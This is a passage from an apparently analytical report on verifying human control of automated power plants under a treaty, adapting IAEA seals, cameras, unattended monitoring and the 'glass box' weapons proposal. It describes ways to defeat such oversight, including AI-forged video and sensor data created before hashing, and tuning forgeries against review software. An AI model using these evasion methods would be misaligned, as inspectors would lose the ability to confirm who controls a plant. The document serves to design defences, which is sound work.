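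This kind of matching has worked at American nuclear plants. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-30* (1992) describes how investigators at Oyster Creek compared security door records with the logs of staff who walked round the plant taking readings, and found that several staff had recorded rounds they had not made. After the notice, the NRC inspected other plants and found that at least 30 sites had one or more discrepancies between their security computer records and written logs.

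The people who falsified the logs at Oyster Creek did not control the door records, but a plant company that wanted to hide empty posts would control the roster, the payroll and the gate records, and could make all three agree. The state, though not the company, could also alter the licensing, tax and social insurance records. Nuclear inspectors deal with this problem by taking their own measurements. The equivalent would be to check shifts at random, so that the inspectorate had confirmed some entries itself.

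Honest mistakes would be a more routine problem. CMS's *Staffing Data Submission Payroll Based Journal (PBJ)* describes a staffing account that the United States already runs for nursing homes. CMS is the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. By law, nursing homes must report the hours of their care staff, including agency and contract workers, from payroll and other auditable records. The US health department's inspector general audited the hours that homes had reported for registered nurses in March 2024. HHS OIG's *CMS's Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information* reports that 45 of 100 sampled items included hours that the records did not support, a net total of 748.5 hours. For two more items, the homes provided no documents to support 336 hours.

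These figures suggest that an inspectorate would spend much of its time on poor bookkeeping, at least at first, though they don't show how many of the errors were deliberate. At the reference plant, an error rate of 1% would produce about 55 mismatches a year, as many as if the company had left one post empty for 55 shifts. Inspectors would need to look for patterns. Forgotten passes and late swaps should be scattered through the year, while a company testing its software would probably prefer quiet nights and weekends. A careful company could scatter its empty posts too, so inspectors would still have to ask for an explanation of each mismatch while the people involved remembered the shift.

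### What a balanced ledger would leave open

Nuclear accounts rely on the conservation of matter, so if the measurements are good and the books balance, the material is still there. Attention is not conserved in this way, so accounts of operators' hours can balance even when the operators are not running the plant. The reference plant could employ 26 licensed people, pay them correctly and have five of them at their posts in every shift while software ran the plant. The hours would add up, and inspectors would find no false entries because the records would be accurate.

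Operators' attention can vary even when their paperwork is in order. The NRC reviewed companies' responses to its notice and learned that some operators thought a signature in the log meant only that somebody had done the round, not necessarily the signer. Several companies found that staff who had to make more than one round in a shift were generally rigorous on the first and much less so on the second. Managers at one plant worked out that nobody could reasonably complete the required rounds in the time available. Inspectors could discover that last problem by arithmetic, just as they could reject a roster of 12 people, but they could not tell from hours and pay how carefully someone had made a second round.

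Inspectors could use the ledger to disprove some declarations by showing that a company employed too few people, that an operator's licence had expired, or that someone on the roster had been at another plant that night. They could not use it to confirm that the people at the posts controlled anything.

It would still make a sham more expensive. The company would have to hire and train about 26 people and bring in five for every shift, which would cost nearly as much as obeying the rule. That should deter a company that wants to automate to save wages, but it would do little to deter one that wants software because it reacts faster, since that company could install the software and keep paying the staff.

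## Using seals and cameras in a control room

Containment and surveillance could give inspectors evidence that does not depend on the plant company's records. Under a staffing rule, seals could protect the manual controls and close off unused routes into the control system, and cameras could show whether people were at their posts.

### How nuclear seals work

A seal fastens the moving part of a container to the fixed part, such as a lid to a drum, so that nobody can open it without leaving a sign. It provides no physical protection. The IAEA examines the container, the wire or cable that closes it and the seal as one system, because an intact seal means little if someone has cut a hole in the back of the drum. Inspectors can also map part of a container's surface with a laser, as they did in 2024 on spent-fuel casks in Canada.

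The traditional metal seal, in use since the 1960s, is about the size of a coin. The inspector passes a wire around the item, threads it through the seal's base and snaps a copper cap on top. The agency keeps an image of the unique markings inside the seal, such as random scratches and smears of solder. On a later visit the inspector checks the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff compare the markings with the image. These seals are cheap and simple, but each can be used only once and can't be verified until it is back in Vienna.

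Inspectors can check a newer seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, on the spot. IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022) describes how the inspector enters the seal's location in a reader and takes three reference photographs, then compares them with new ones on the next visit. The IAEA reported in 2025 that it was gradually replacing the metal seals with this type. Another seal, also checked in place, uses a loop of plastic optical fibres instead of a wire. It traps the fibre ends in a random pattern, which the inspector lights up and photographs.

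Electronic seals check continuously whether they have been opened. One model sends a pulse of light around a fibre-optic loop about eight times a second and stores the date, time and duration of every opening. Staff can open and close the seal repeatedly, and inspectors can read it on site or remotely. If someone breaks into the housing, the seal erases the secret keys that prove its identity. A successor model was in use at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025.

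Checking a seal can show whether someone opened what it secures. An electronic seal can also show when and for how long, but no seal can show who opened it or why. The IAEA does not treat a broken seal as proof that material is missing, because people also break seals by accident or in an emergency. The agency expects to hear about such breaks by the fastest means available, and its inspectors then verify the material itself to check whether any is missing.

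Where material is hard to reach, the IAEA often covers a possible diversion route with two devices that do not share a weakness, such as a seal and a camera. If each device missed one opening in ten, and their failures were unrelated, one opening in a hundred would go undetected by both. Two devices on the same power supply would not give that protection, because one power cut could stop both.

All of this equipment has to keep up with new ways of defeating it. Independent specialists assess every type of seal for vulnerabilities. In *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the IAEA asked for outside help to detect breaches of its unattended equipment quickly, particularly as new technology creates new threats.

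### What to seal at the reference plant

Inspectors at the reference plant would first test the controls and trace the cables, then seal the equipment in the state they had verified. They could seal six kinds of object.

| Object | What an intact seal would support | Ordinary work that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinets holding the relays and wiring behind the hand controls | Nobody has opened the doors since inspectors tested the controls | Replacing a relay or power supply; periodic tests |
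| Unused network ports | Nobody has plugged anything into that port | Connecting a laptop to diagnose a fault; replacing a network switch |
| Unplugged remote-control cables | The cable has stayed unplugged | Getting urgent help from a supplier; testing the line |
| Switches between manual and automatic, or local and remote, control | The switch has stayed in its declared position | Start-up, shutdown, tests and equipment faults |
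| Spare consoles | Nobody has reconnected the console | Tests, training or failure of the main console |
| The main control-room door | Nobody has gone in or out | Every shift change |

The cabinets are the best candidates for seals because staff seldom need to open them. Inspectors could use electronic seals and compare their logs with the plant's maintenance records. A forty-minute opening would need little explanation if a technician was replacing a power supply at the time, but the plant would have to explain a six-hour opening on a Sunday night with no job on record. Even if the seal is intact, inspectors should ask an operator to use the controls at each visit, because a relay can fail inside a closed cabinet.

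Most unused ports and unplugged cables should stay as they are for years, so cheap single-use seals would do. However, each seal would cover only one port or cable, so inspectors would need a complete list of the ports and cables, and they could not seal wireless connections.

Mode switches need more care, because an operator who hesitates to break a seal during an emergency could make an accident worse. The switch should sit under a cover that the operator can lift without tools, with an electronic seal that records the opening. The rule should state that lifting the cover is not in itself a violation. On many newer control systems, the mode is a setting on a screen, so there may be no switch to cover.

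Sealing the main door would be pointless because staff would break the seal at every shift change. If five people arrive and five leave at each of three daily changes, they pass through the door at least 10,950 times a year. An intact seal on the only door in the morning would mean that the night shift had not arrived. Door seals would make sense only for an emergency exit or a disused control room. For a row of cabinets, the inspectorate might use the IAEA's laser curtain, which detects anyone entering a defined area and saves inspectors from sealing each cask in a store separately. The IAEA had installed it at five facilities by the end of 2024.

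Maintenance would create a lot of work. If the reference plant had 40 sealed objects and staff opened each one twice a year, it would have 80 openings a year. 300 such plants would have 24,000, about the number of seals the IAEA verified worldwide in 2025. Inspectors could not attend every opening. The IAEA lets a facility's staff attach one of its electronic seals themselves, provided that inspectors verify it before anyone removes it. The inspectorate could do the same, but it would have to rely on the company's account of what happened while a cabinet was open. Inspectors could test the hand controls again, but they would not learn from the test who had been running the plant in the meantime.

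### From storage halls to control rooms

Nuclear surveillance cameras work best where little happens, as in a pond full of spent fuel. The agency typically uses two or more to cover the whole area. It sets the interval between pictures so that at least two would show a moving object, which reveals the direction of travel. If lifting a cask out of view takes at least 20 minutes, for example, the camera must take a picture at least every 10 minutes. A change in the scene or a signal from another sensor can also trigger a picture. Cameras need adequate light, so the agency has developed battery-powered backup lamps.

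Inspectors review the pictures with software that picks out changes in the scene. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning software for this at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The IAEA reported that the software saved inspectors a substantial amount of time.

In a control room, inspectors would need to detect people's absence rather than changes in the scene. People move about there all day, so a trigger based on changes would go off constantly. Under the sample obligation, each post may be vacant for a total of 15 minutes per shift, which might consist of several short breaks. A picture every minute gives 480 per post per shift, so more than about 15 pictures of an empty post would suggest a breach. With a picture every five minutes, a 15-minute absence would appear in only about three pictures, too few to distinguish it reliably from an absence of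 10 or 20 minutes.

Ordinary movement would still cause false alarms, such as when an operator walks to a wall panel, crouches behind a desk or is hidden behind a colleague. The declaration should define each post as an area around the controls, not a chair, and two cameras should view it from different sides. Toilets and kitchens should have no cameras, so time spent there would count towards the 15 minutes unless a licensed colleague took over. If the review software still wrongly marked one post-shift in 200 as vacant, the reference plant would have about 27 false alarms a year, and someone would have to check the pictures each time.

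Identifying people would be harder than reading the number on a fuel assembly, because a picture of someone at a console does not show whether she holds a licence. Face recognition could match her to a licence photograph but would seriously intrude on her privacy. A less intrusive design would have operators sign in with a licence card while the cameras only counted people. Operators could lend each other their cards, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit and compare the faces in the room with the licence photographs.

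### The cost of review

Photographing each of five posts at one plant once a minute would produce about 2.6 million pictures a year. A person looking at two pictures a second would need 365 hours to review them. Reviewing the pictures from 300 plants would take about 64 full-time staff, while the IAEA has roughly 270 inspectors for all its work.

Reviewing a random sample would cost far less. The IAEA estimates the size of its samples with this formula, rounding up:

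> n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, D is the number of false ones that inspectors want to be able to detect, and β is the accepted chance of missing them all. If 55 of 1,095 shifts are unstaffed and inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing them all, they need to check 45 shifts. Drawing one shift at random each week would give 52 a year and would reveal a complete withdrawal of staff within about two weeks. A reviewer could look through those 52 shifts in 17 hours, so about three people could cover 300 plants. The company must not know in advance which shifts the inspectorate will draw.

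The sample would be much less likely to catch occasional cheating. If a company left only ten shifts unstaffed, each in a different week, reviewers would have about a 39% chance of drawing at least one of them. Software could scan the remaining footage and flag shifts for a person to check. According to IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), a report on a workshop with outside experts, AI already makes reviewing surveillance footage more efficient but cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. The report also says that small, specialised models can be more transparent than large ones and sometimes perform better. A small model would be suitable for counting people in a room, and the inspectorate could test it on footage for which inspectors already knew the count.

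### Privacy and labour law

Cameras in the reference plant's control room would film the same 26 or so people for years, unlike a camera over a fuel pond, which mostly films water. Those people or their unions could reasonably object. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that negotiators of nuclear inspections were under pressure to respect privacy rights, protect secrets, limit disruption and avoid the need for new legislation.

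Filming operators in the European Union would probably require new legislation. Under Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who films identifiable people needs a legal ground. Consent is a weak ground at work, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. A legal duty or a task in the public interest would be firmer, but Article 6 requires EU or national law to set out that duty or task. Article 5 limits the data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and limits how long anyone may keep it. Article 9 prohibits using biometric data, such as face scans, to identify people, with narrow exceptions.

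Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned systems that infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An inspectorate could not use software to judge from operators' faces whether they were anxious or content. The act's preamble treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so the ban would not cover software that detects drowsiness.

Case law allows some filming of employees at work. In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), which concerned hidden cameras in a supermarket, the European Court of Human Rights said that the privacy employees can expect is very high in toilets and cloakrooms, high in closed offices, and lower in places that colleagues or the public can see. The court accepted the filming partly because it lasted only ten days and the shop suspected theft. Permanently filming people who are not suspected of anything would need a stronger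 justification.

Labour law may also require staff representatives to agree to the cameras. Germany's Works Constitution Act requires a works council's agreement before a company installs equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, unless a law or collective agreement already settles the matter. In the United States, federal wiretap law generally forbids recording a private conversation without the consent of at least one participant. That is a good reason for the cameras not to record sound, and inspectors would not need sound to count people.

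The system could also collect less if each camera reduced people to silhouettes before storing a picture. This would hide faces and the contents of screens, but reviewers could no longer tell a licensed operator from a visitor. The plant company would still know from its roster who each silhouette was, so any pictures it held would probably remain personal data. A sensor that detects people without taking a picture might be better. The IAEA lists non-optical surveillance among its priorities for future systems, though it does not mention control rooms.

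Footage could also stay at the plant in a sealed recorder that the company could not read. The inspectorate would see only the shifts it drew for review, and the recorder could delete the rest after two months. This would give staff a good deal of privacy, but inspectors who received a tip-off in August about the previous winter would have no footage left to check.

Staff would also want a guarantee that managers could not use the footage to discipline them. American aviation law is a partial model because it forbids federal accident investigators from publicly releasing cockpit voice or video recordings. Some operators might accept cameras with this guarantee, because it would protect their jobs and the footage could support them if a manager told them to leave their posts.

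### Control through permitted connections

The IAEA uses seals and cameras to cover every credible route out of a facility, so that nuclear material passes only through points where it can be measured. This is practical because moving a fuel assembly requires a hatch and usually a crane. Routes for commands are harder to cover because a command needs only a data connection. A working power station may have to keep several connections open, such as those for software updates from suppliers and requests from the grid company to raise or lower output.

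The software that runs the plant could therefore start making decisions reserved for people without anyone opening a cabinet or using a forbidden port. A permitted update might add this ability, or the control system might already have it, turned off by a setting that someone could change. In either case, the seals would be intact and the cameras would still show five people at their posts.

Hardware could close some of these routes. A one-way data link lets measurements leave the plant but cannot carry anything back. If inspectors tested such a link and then sealed it, an intact seal would support the much stronger claim that no command had entered by that route. The grid company could telephone its requests to an operator, who would enter them by hand. But software updates would still need a way in, and software already inside the plant could run without an outside connection. Inspectors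 would have to check which software was installed and obtain a record of where each command came from.

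## Recording human control actions and sending the data abroad

To find out where each command at a plant came from, an inspectorate would need instruments that record around the clock with no inspector present. The IAEA has long used such instruments to track nuclear material. The closest existing design for recording human commands comes from a proposal to ban autonomous weapons.

### How unattended monitoring works

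An unattended monitoring system has one or more sensors and a cabinet designed to reveal tampering. The cabinet holds a computer, electronics that collect the signals, and a backup supply for short power cuts. Most of the sensors detect radiation, but others measure temperature, flow, vibration or electromagnetic fields. According to the IAEA's 2011 equipment handbook, staff in Vienna first run each system on simulated signals for at least 90 days, which was then the typical interval between inspectors' visits.

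Inspectors can learn a lot from a few well-placed sensors. At CANDU reactors, detectors count passing bundles of spent fuel and record their direction, even when two travel together. At some research reactors, an instrument measures the temperature and flow of the cooling water to calculate the reactor's heat output. Inspectors compare the result with the power level the state declared, because a reactor running harder than declared could be making extra plutonium.

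Remote monitoring began in 1997. The number of systems sending data to the agency grew from six in 1999 to 233 in 2010, of which 140 were camera systems and 93 were radiation monitors. Every night the data centre in Vienna also collected each system's "state of health", such as its battery level and any signs of tampering, so technicians could often deal with a fault before it stopped the recording. A connection cost about as much per month as a household internet line.

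Inspectors need to know that the data came from the right instrument, that nobody has altered them, and when the instrument recorded them. The instrument signs its data, using a secret key to compute a code that inspectors can check. Someone without the key cannot produce a valid code for altered data. The signed data also include a time or a running count, so nobody can pass off an earlier recording as current. Encryption separately stops outsiders from reading the data.

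The IAEA also withholds some data from the company that runs the plant. If the company knew an instrument's exact readings and accuracy, it could remove small amounts of material and adjust its declarations to keep the discrepancy within the measurement error. If it saw a report that a backup battery was failing, it would know when to cut the power.

The agency uses some instruments that belong to plant operators. For example, one company owns a system of 142 neutron detectors, spread through an area where its plant processes plutonium powder, and shares it with inspectors. Sharing avoids installing duplicate equipment, but inspectors then have to confirm that the signal they receive is the one the detectors produced.

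### The automated plutonium plant at Tokai

Japan's Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF) is at Tokai, but is separate from the reprocessing plant there that came up 206 kg short. It made mixed plutonium and uranium fuel for two fast reactors, Joyo and Monju. Robots moved the fuel, and people generally could not enter the area while the robots were working. Menlove (2019) explains in *Unattended Safeguards Systems for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF) in Japan* that inspectors took samples to a separate measuring station at other facilities but could not do so at PFPF, because the robots' special containers could not easily leave the production line. The company running the plant began working on a solution with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States in 1986 and made a formal agreement with the US Department of Energy in 1988, according to *Achievement of safeguards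 development at the plutonium fuel production facility*.

The instruments counted neutrons. Some plutonium isotopes split spontaneously and release several neutrons at almost the same moment. A counter placed around a container records how often neutrons arrive together, and inspectors can convert that rate into a mass of plutonium if they know the mix of isotopes. *Safeguards Instrumentation for Continuous Unattended Monitoring in Plutonium Fuel Fabrication Plants* (Menlove, Miller and colleagues, 1993) describes counters for incoming powder, material in process, finished fuel assemblies and waste drums. The counters could store up to a month of data, and the inspectors lost no data to equipment failures in the first three years. Duplicate equipment probably helped. *Unattended Mode Operation of Specialized NDA Systems* (Klosterbuer, Painter and colleagues, 1989) reports that the cabinet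 beside each detector held two sets of counting electronics and two computers.

Inspectors had several ways to check that the data were genuine. They sealed the detectors and cabinets, and the cables between them ran in plain view. Inspectors could swap the electronics for standard IAEA equipment, reload the software, and test the whole system with a radioactive source of known strength. Cameras monitored the detectors. The detectors also provided a partial check on the cameras, because they continuously recorded the room's background radiation, and a passing container of fuel would raise the count even if someone had tampered with the pictures.

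Even so, the plant developed a large discrepancy. Plutonium powder stuck to the inside of its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which it processed the fuel. Officials had known of the problem since 1988, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group. *Holdup Counters for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility* (Abedin-Zadeh, Miller and colleagues, 1990) describes the movable neutron counters that engineers built to measure the powder from outside. In 1993 Menlove and colleagues expected that inspectors would be able to treat the stuck plutonium as measured stock, removing a large source of uncertainty.

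By 1994 the plant's material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg, more than eight significant quantities. Lyman puts the overall uncertainty of the glovebox measurements at about 15%. Even if all 69 kg was in the gloveboxes, the uncertainty would be about 10 kg, so the IAEA could not use these measurements to rule out that someone had taken enough for a bomb.

The agency wanted the company to cut open the gloveboxes so the plutonium could be removed and analysed. The company resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a research and advocacy group in Washington, disclosed the discrepancy in 1994. Japanese officials said they had hidden nothing from the IAEA but had not thought the matter suitable for a public announcement, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* (1994). In a statement reproduced by the IAEA (1994), North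 Korea, which the IAEA suspected of concealing plutonium, accused the agency of bias. The company then shut the plant, spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing gloveboxes, and announced in November 1996 that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for.

The instruments also needed updating as the plant changed. *Advanced Material Accountancy Glove Box Assay System for Process Material at PFPF* (Maruyama, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2001) describes a counter installed in 1989 that had become a bottleneck because improvements to the production line meant inspectors needed more samples. Additives in the fuel had also made its results less precise. An upgraded version, installed in August 2000, was up to 1.85 times as efficient at detecting neutrons.

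The counters at PFPF worked reliably, but one important measurement was too imprecise, and the IAEA and the company disagreed about what to do next. An inspectorate that verifies human operation could face a similar dispute if its instruments recorded a command that nobody could explain. The treaty should therefore settle in advance when inspectors may have a plant stopped to trace a command, and who pays for the lost production.

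### The glass box

A remotely operated weapon poses much the same problem as an automated power station. A drone can look identical whether a person or its own software chooses the targets, and a software update may be enough to switch between them. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software had no autonomous option. They proposed checking afterwards whether a person had controlled each attack. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign for limits on military robots, published the paper.

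In this design, the state records the video and other data shown to the operator, a view of the operator's hands and console, and the commands that the console received. The state keeps the whole record, which also includes codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. These codes could be stored on physical keys that both people must guard and that the weapon needs in order to work.

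A separate device at the console computes a hash of the record and stores it with the time of the command. A hash is a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes even one bit of the record. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, its hardware and software are open to everyone. Inspectors visit periodically to collect the hashes and check that the boxes are working. They cannot reconstruct the record from a hash, so a thief who stole their database would learn nothing useful about the attacks. If another state later alleges that a weapon acted on its own, the accused state produces its record and inspectors compute the hash again. If it matches the stored hash, nobody has altered the record since the attack.

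A second glass box on the weapon detects the shot and records its time. Immediately after the attack, the console's box sends its hash and time stamp to the weapon's box. Inspectors can then check that the command came before the shot and that this console was in contact with this weapon.

*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) restates the design and adds some practical details. States could put the hashes on a national server for inspectors to download over a secure link. Inspectors would request the original records for a random selection of attacks, or when they had doubts. They would wait until the data no longer mattered to the fighting, which would take months but probably not much more than a year. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record remote attacks. But the scheme still needs development and testing, and Altmann acknowledges that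 researchers have yet to study systematically how states might cheat.

Later work has looked for evidence that does not depend on the state's own records. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025), which does not discuss the glass box, suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person and for more drones than the available operators could control. Investigators could also examine wreckage, because a drone with no means of receiving commands must have operated without human control.

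Response speed would be weaker evidence of human control at a power station than in a weapon. A two-second delay added to imitate a human operator may make a weapon lose its target, but software could add the same delay to most of a plant's commands with almost no effect on its operation.

### Recording one valve command

The glass box could be adapted for the reference plant. Suppose the plant has had an emergency shutdown during the night and a control-room operator opens the main steam valve to restart the turbine. Under the proposed declaration, only a person may make this decision. She inserts her key, presses the button at 02:14:07 and confirms. The valve starts to move a second later.

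| Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| What her screens showed for the two minutes before the command | Plant company |
| Video of her hands and the console | Plant company |
| The key she used, and the command as the console received it | Plant company |
| Hash of these records, with the time and a serial number | Console glass box, then the inspectorate |
| Time and extent of the valve's movement | The inspectorate, from its own sealed sensor |
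| Steam flow and electrical output | Plant company and inspectorate, from shared instruments |
| Electricity delivered to the grid | Grid company |

The serial number is an addition to Gubrud and Altmann's design. Inspectors could use a hash to detect a changed record but not a missing one. If each record had a number and included the previous record's hash, deleting one would leave a visible gap. The console record should also include a long random number, because a log entry such as "main steam valve opened, 02:14" is so predictable that someone with only its hash could otherwise guess the entry and check the guess against the hash.

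If operators gave 30 such commands a shift, the plant would produce 32,850 records a year. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes and a time stamp about eight, so a year of records would take up about 1.3 megabytes, less than many photographs. Two minutes of video for each command would total 1,095 hours, or roughly one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. The company would have to keep these clips for at least a year, even if it deleted other control-room footage after two months.

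The scheme would not work for valves that software moves constantly to regulate the turbine's speed, as the sample obligation allows. For those valves, the glass box should instead record each change an operator makes to the output target. The inspectorate could then measure the plant's output independently, as is done at research reactors. If output moved outside the permitted band with no matching command in the log, and inspectors had ruled out innocent causes such as equipment faults, then either the company had left something out or a command had come by another route. The declaration would need to list those innocent causes.

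Only the hashes, the valve sensor's data, the output readings and the instruments' state of health would need to go abroad. Many states would object to any foreign connection to a power station. A one-way link would prevent anyone from sending commands over it, but it would also prevent the inspectorate from adjusting its sensors remotely, as the IAEA can with its own. Inspectors would have to update software and correct clocks during visits. The clocks matter because a drift of two seconds could make the valve appear to have moved before the operator pressed the button.

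### An unaltered record is not proof of a human decision

A matching hash is evidence only that the record has not changed since the glass box processed it. If software had opened the valve through the console while the operator was away, an accurate record of that would also have a matching hash.

Showing that a person acted requires other evidence. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it "is difficult" to prove that a particular person gave a command. An operator can lend her key to a colleague or leave it in the console. If the valve's circuit at the reference plant ran through a physical button that no network connection could bypass, software alone could not open the valve. The inspectorate's sensor could record the button's contact closing. This would show that something had pressed the button, and the video would be evidence that a hand did.

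None of these records would establish that the person made the decision. Gubrud and Altmann address this through legal standards instead of recordings. Under their standards, a commander must have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment, and must otherwise hold fire. An equivalent rule for the reference plant might require the operator to check the steam pressure and temperature herself before restarting. The recording of her screens could show whether those readings were available and whether software had already recommended opening the valve. If she confirmed the recommendation within a second, inspectors would have reason to ask questions, but she might have already decided ten minutes earlier.

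### Evidence forged before the hash

If the company replaced the camera's signal before it reached the glass box, the box would compute a valid hash for the forged video, and the video would pass when inspectors later checked it against that hash.

Forged recordings were a smaller problem in 2013, when a convincing video of a particular person's hands would have taken a lot of skilled work. The IAEA's 2025 workshop report on AI notes that models can now generate high-quality video and simulate human behaviour, and that deepfakes can be images, video, audio or text. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (2024), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, warns about manipulated satellite images. A log of button presses is easier to forge than any of these because it is only a list of times and commands.

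The hash would still make forgery harder. Without it, a company could wait until inspectors asked about a command and then spend weeks preparing a false record. If the plant sent out hashes every few minutes, the company would have to forge each record as the command happened, before knowing which ones inspectors would request. At 30 commands a shift, it would have to forge 30 records, and a mistake in any of them could expose it months later.

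The inspectorate could also use cameras that sign each picture inside their own sealed housing, so that the company couldn't substitute a false signal on a cable before the signing. The company could still put a screen or a staged scene in front of the lens, so inspectors would need sensors that measure different things. PFPF's neutron counters, which provided a check on its cameras, are a good model. In a control room, the inspectorate could combine video with readings from the contact in the button, a pressure sensor in the floor and a carbon dioxide sensor, since the breath of five people raises the carbon dioxide level in a closed room.

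Many sensors would not help much if all their data passed through one computer before signing. A company that controlled that computer could use a single AI model to generate video, floor pressure and button presses that agreed with one another. Each sensor should therefore have its own key and housing, and inspectors should test each one separately. A forger would then have to tamper with every housing or give every sensor false physical inputs at the same time. It might be cheaper to pay someone to sit there and press the button, and the sensors would record real presses even though that person was not in charge.

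Random challenges could make live forgery even harder. Once a shift, at an unpredictable time, a sealed device in the control room would display a number, and an operator would have a few minutes to set it on a mechanical dial in view of a camera. Old footage would not show the right number. The device should wait while an alarm is active, to avoid distracting anyone in an emergency. A company could keep one person in the room just to turn the dial, so a correct setting would be evidence that someone was present, but not that five operators were working.

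Evidence from outside the company would be useful because the company could not generate it. The grid company's meters would show when the plant restarted, and Altmann suggests collecting information from witnesses. Neither would show who had restarted it, but an operator who remembered being at home that night could expose a forgery that no sensor had detected.

### Using AI to review the data

An inspectorate covering hundreds of plants would be tempted to use AI to compare all these records. The IAEA's workshop report recommends exploring models that can spot unexpected movements in surveillance data and predict when cameras will fail, and suggests combining data from several sensors. At the reference plant, software could check within seconds whether the records of the button, the valve and the steam flow agreed.

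A treaty meant to limit AI can consistently allow software to review these records, because the human-operation requirement restricts what software may do to a plant, and review software that reads a copy of the data cannot open a valve. The danger is that the inspectorate would come to depend on it. If inspectors looked only at the records the software flagged, they would miss any violation it did not flag. That would weaken a rule intended partly to protect against AI systems acting against human interests, especially if the review software and the plant's control software were built on the same model and shared its faults.

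The workshop report leaves safeguards conclusions to people and also warns that large language models will continue to produce plausible but false answers. A stricter arrangement would be sensible for the reference plant. People would still review the weekly random sample of shifts themselves. Software scanning the other shifts could add shifts to the list for human review but never remove one. Even if the software missed every unstaffed shift, the random sample would be as likely to include one as without the software.

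Inspectors should test the software regularly. Because real footage of cheating would be scarce, they could stage 100 vacancies, with operators leaving their posts in various ways, and mix the footage with ordinary shifts. If the software found all 100, inspectors could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 3% of vacancies like those. This test would be a poor measure of how well the software detected forged video, so inspectors would also need to test it on forgeries of their own, and to do so again whenever better video generators appeared.

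They would also have to keep the software's alarm settings secret, although the glass boxes would be open to everyone. A company with a copy of the review software could adjust its forgeries until none of them set off an alarm. The IAEA protects the settings that trigger its cameras for the same reason.

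## Visiting without warning and gaining access to the rest of the site

An inspector who entered the control room without warning at night could still catch a company that forged its plant's records and staged its video. The treaty would have to give inspectors the right to do this. IAEA inspectors have several rights of entry, and states negotiated limits on each.

### What the nuclear agreements allow

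Most visits are *routine inspections*. *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, limits inspectors on these visits to the facility's records and the points in the facility that the agency and the state agreed on in advance. The agency must usually give a week's notice, or 24 hours at facilities that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and must name the inspectors who are coming. The model also limits the total inspection effort, which at a reactor is at most 50 person-days a year. A person-day is up to eight hours of access for one inspector.

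Paragraph 84 of the model lets the agency make some routine inspections unannounced, on the principle of random sampling. Whenever practicable, the agency must still tell the state the general periods in which to expect inspections, so these inspections are not a complete surprise. In a *short-notice random inspection*, the agency picks the date at random and gives less notice than usual. The IAEA uses these inspections at enrichment plants to be more flexible and less predictable (Laughter, McCowan and colleagues, 2012, *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*).

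Complementary access covers more of the site. The model text of the Additional Protocol, as reproduced by IAEA (2026), lets inspectors ask to see any place on a declared site. They may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and apply seals. The IAEA's Board of Governors must approve any other technique.

| Kind of visit | Where inspectors may go | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | Agreed points and records | One week, or 24 hours at the more sensitive facilities |
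| Unannounced routine inspection | Agreed points and records | None |
| Complementary access combined with an inspection or design check on the same site | Any place on the site | Two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances |
| Other complementary access | Any place on a site, and certain other locations | 24 hours |
| Special inspection | Further places, with the state's agreement | Given after consulting the state |

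Complementary access is unsuitable as a routine check on staffing. Under the Protocol, the agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" what a state has declared, and checking every plant's control room dozens of times a year would clearly be systematic. Inspectors must also be selective about the places they visit on a site, and they use complementary access sparingly. Hiroshima for Peace reports that in one period, as pandemic restrictions eased, the IAEA carried out 2,262 inspections and only 140 complementary accesses.

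Complementary access is also limited to regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. The reference plant has about 260 weekday day shifts a year. If inspectors could come only during those, the company could leave the other 835 or so shifts unstaffed with no risk of a visit.

A staffing treaty would therefore need to let inspectors make routine, unannounced visits at any hour, limited to the control room and the route to it. Inspectors could reserve complementary access for the rest of the site.

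### Keeping a visit secret

Inspectors who come from abroad can reveal a visit before they reach the plant, because they need visas and flights, and INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to tell the state when and where they will arrive. The Additional Protocol removes part of this problem by giving the state a month from a request to issue any visa an inspector needs. The visa must be valid for at least a year and, where appropriate, for multiple entries, so the inspector need not apply before each trip. For unannounced visits, basing inspectors in the country would be better still.

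States can also refuse particular inspectors. Under INFCIRC/153, a state has 30 days to say whether it accepts an inspector the agency proposes. Under the Additional Protocol, the agency can treat silence as consent after three months. A state can also ask the agency to withdraw an inspector it has already accepted. These rights give states some protection against spies, but they could be especially harmful under a staffing rule, because few people would know a given make of control system well enough to notice that a console was disconnected, and a state could reject them one by one. The treaty could limit the number of refusals a year, or require the inspectorate to publish them.

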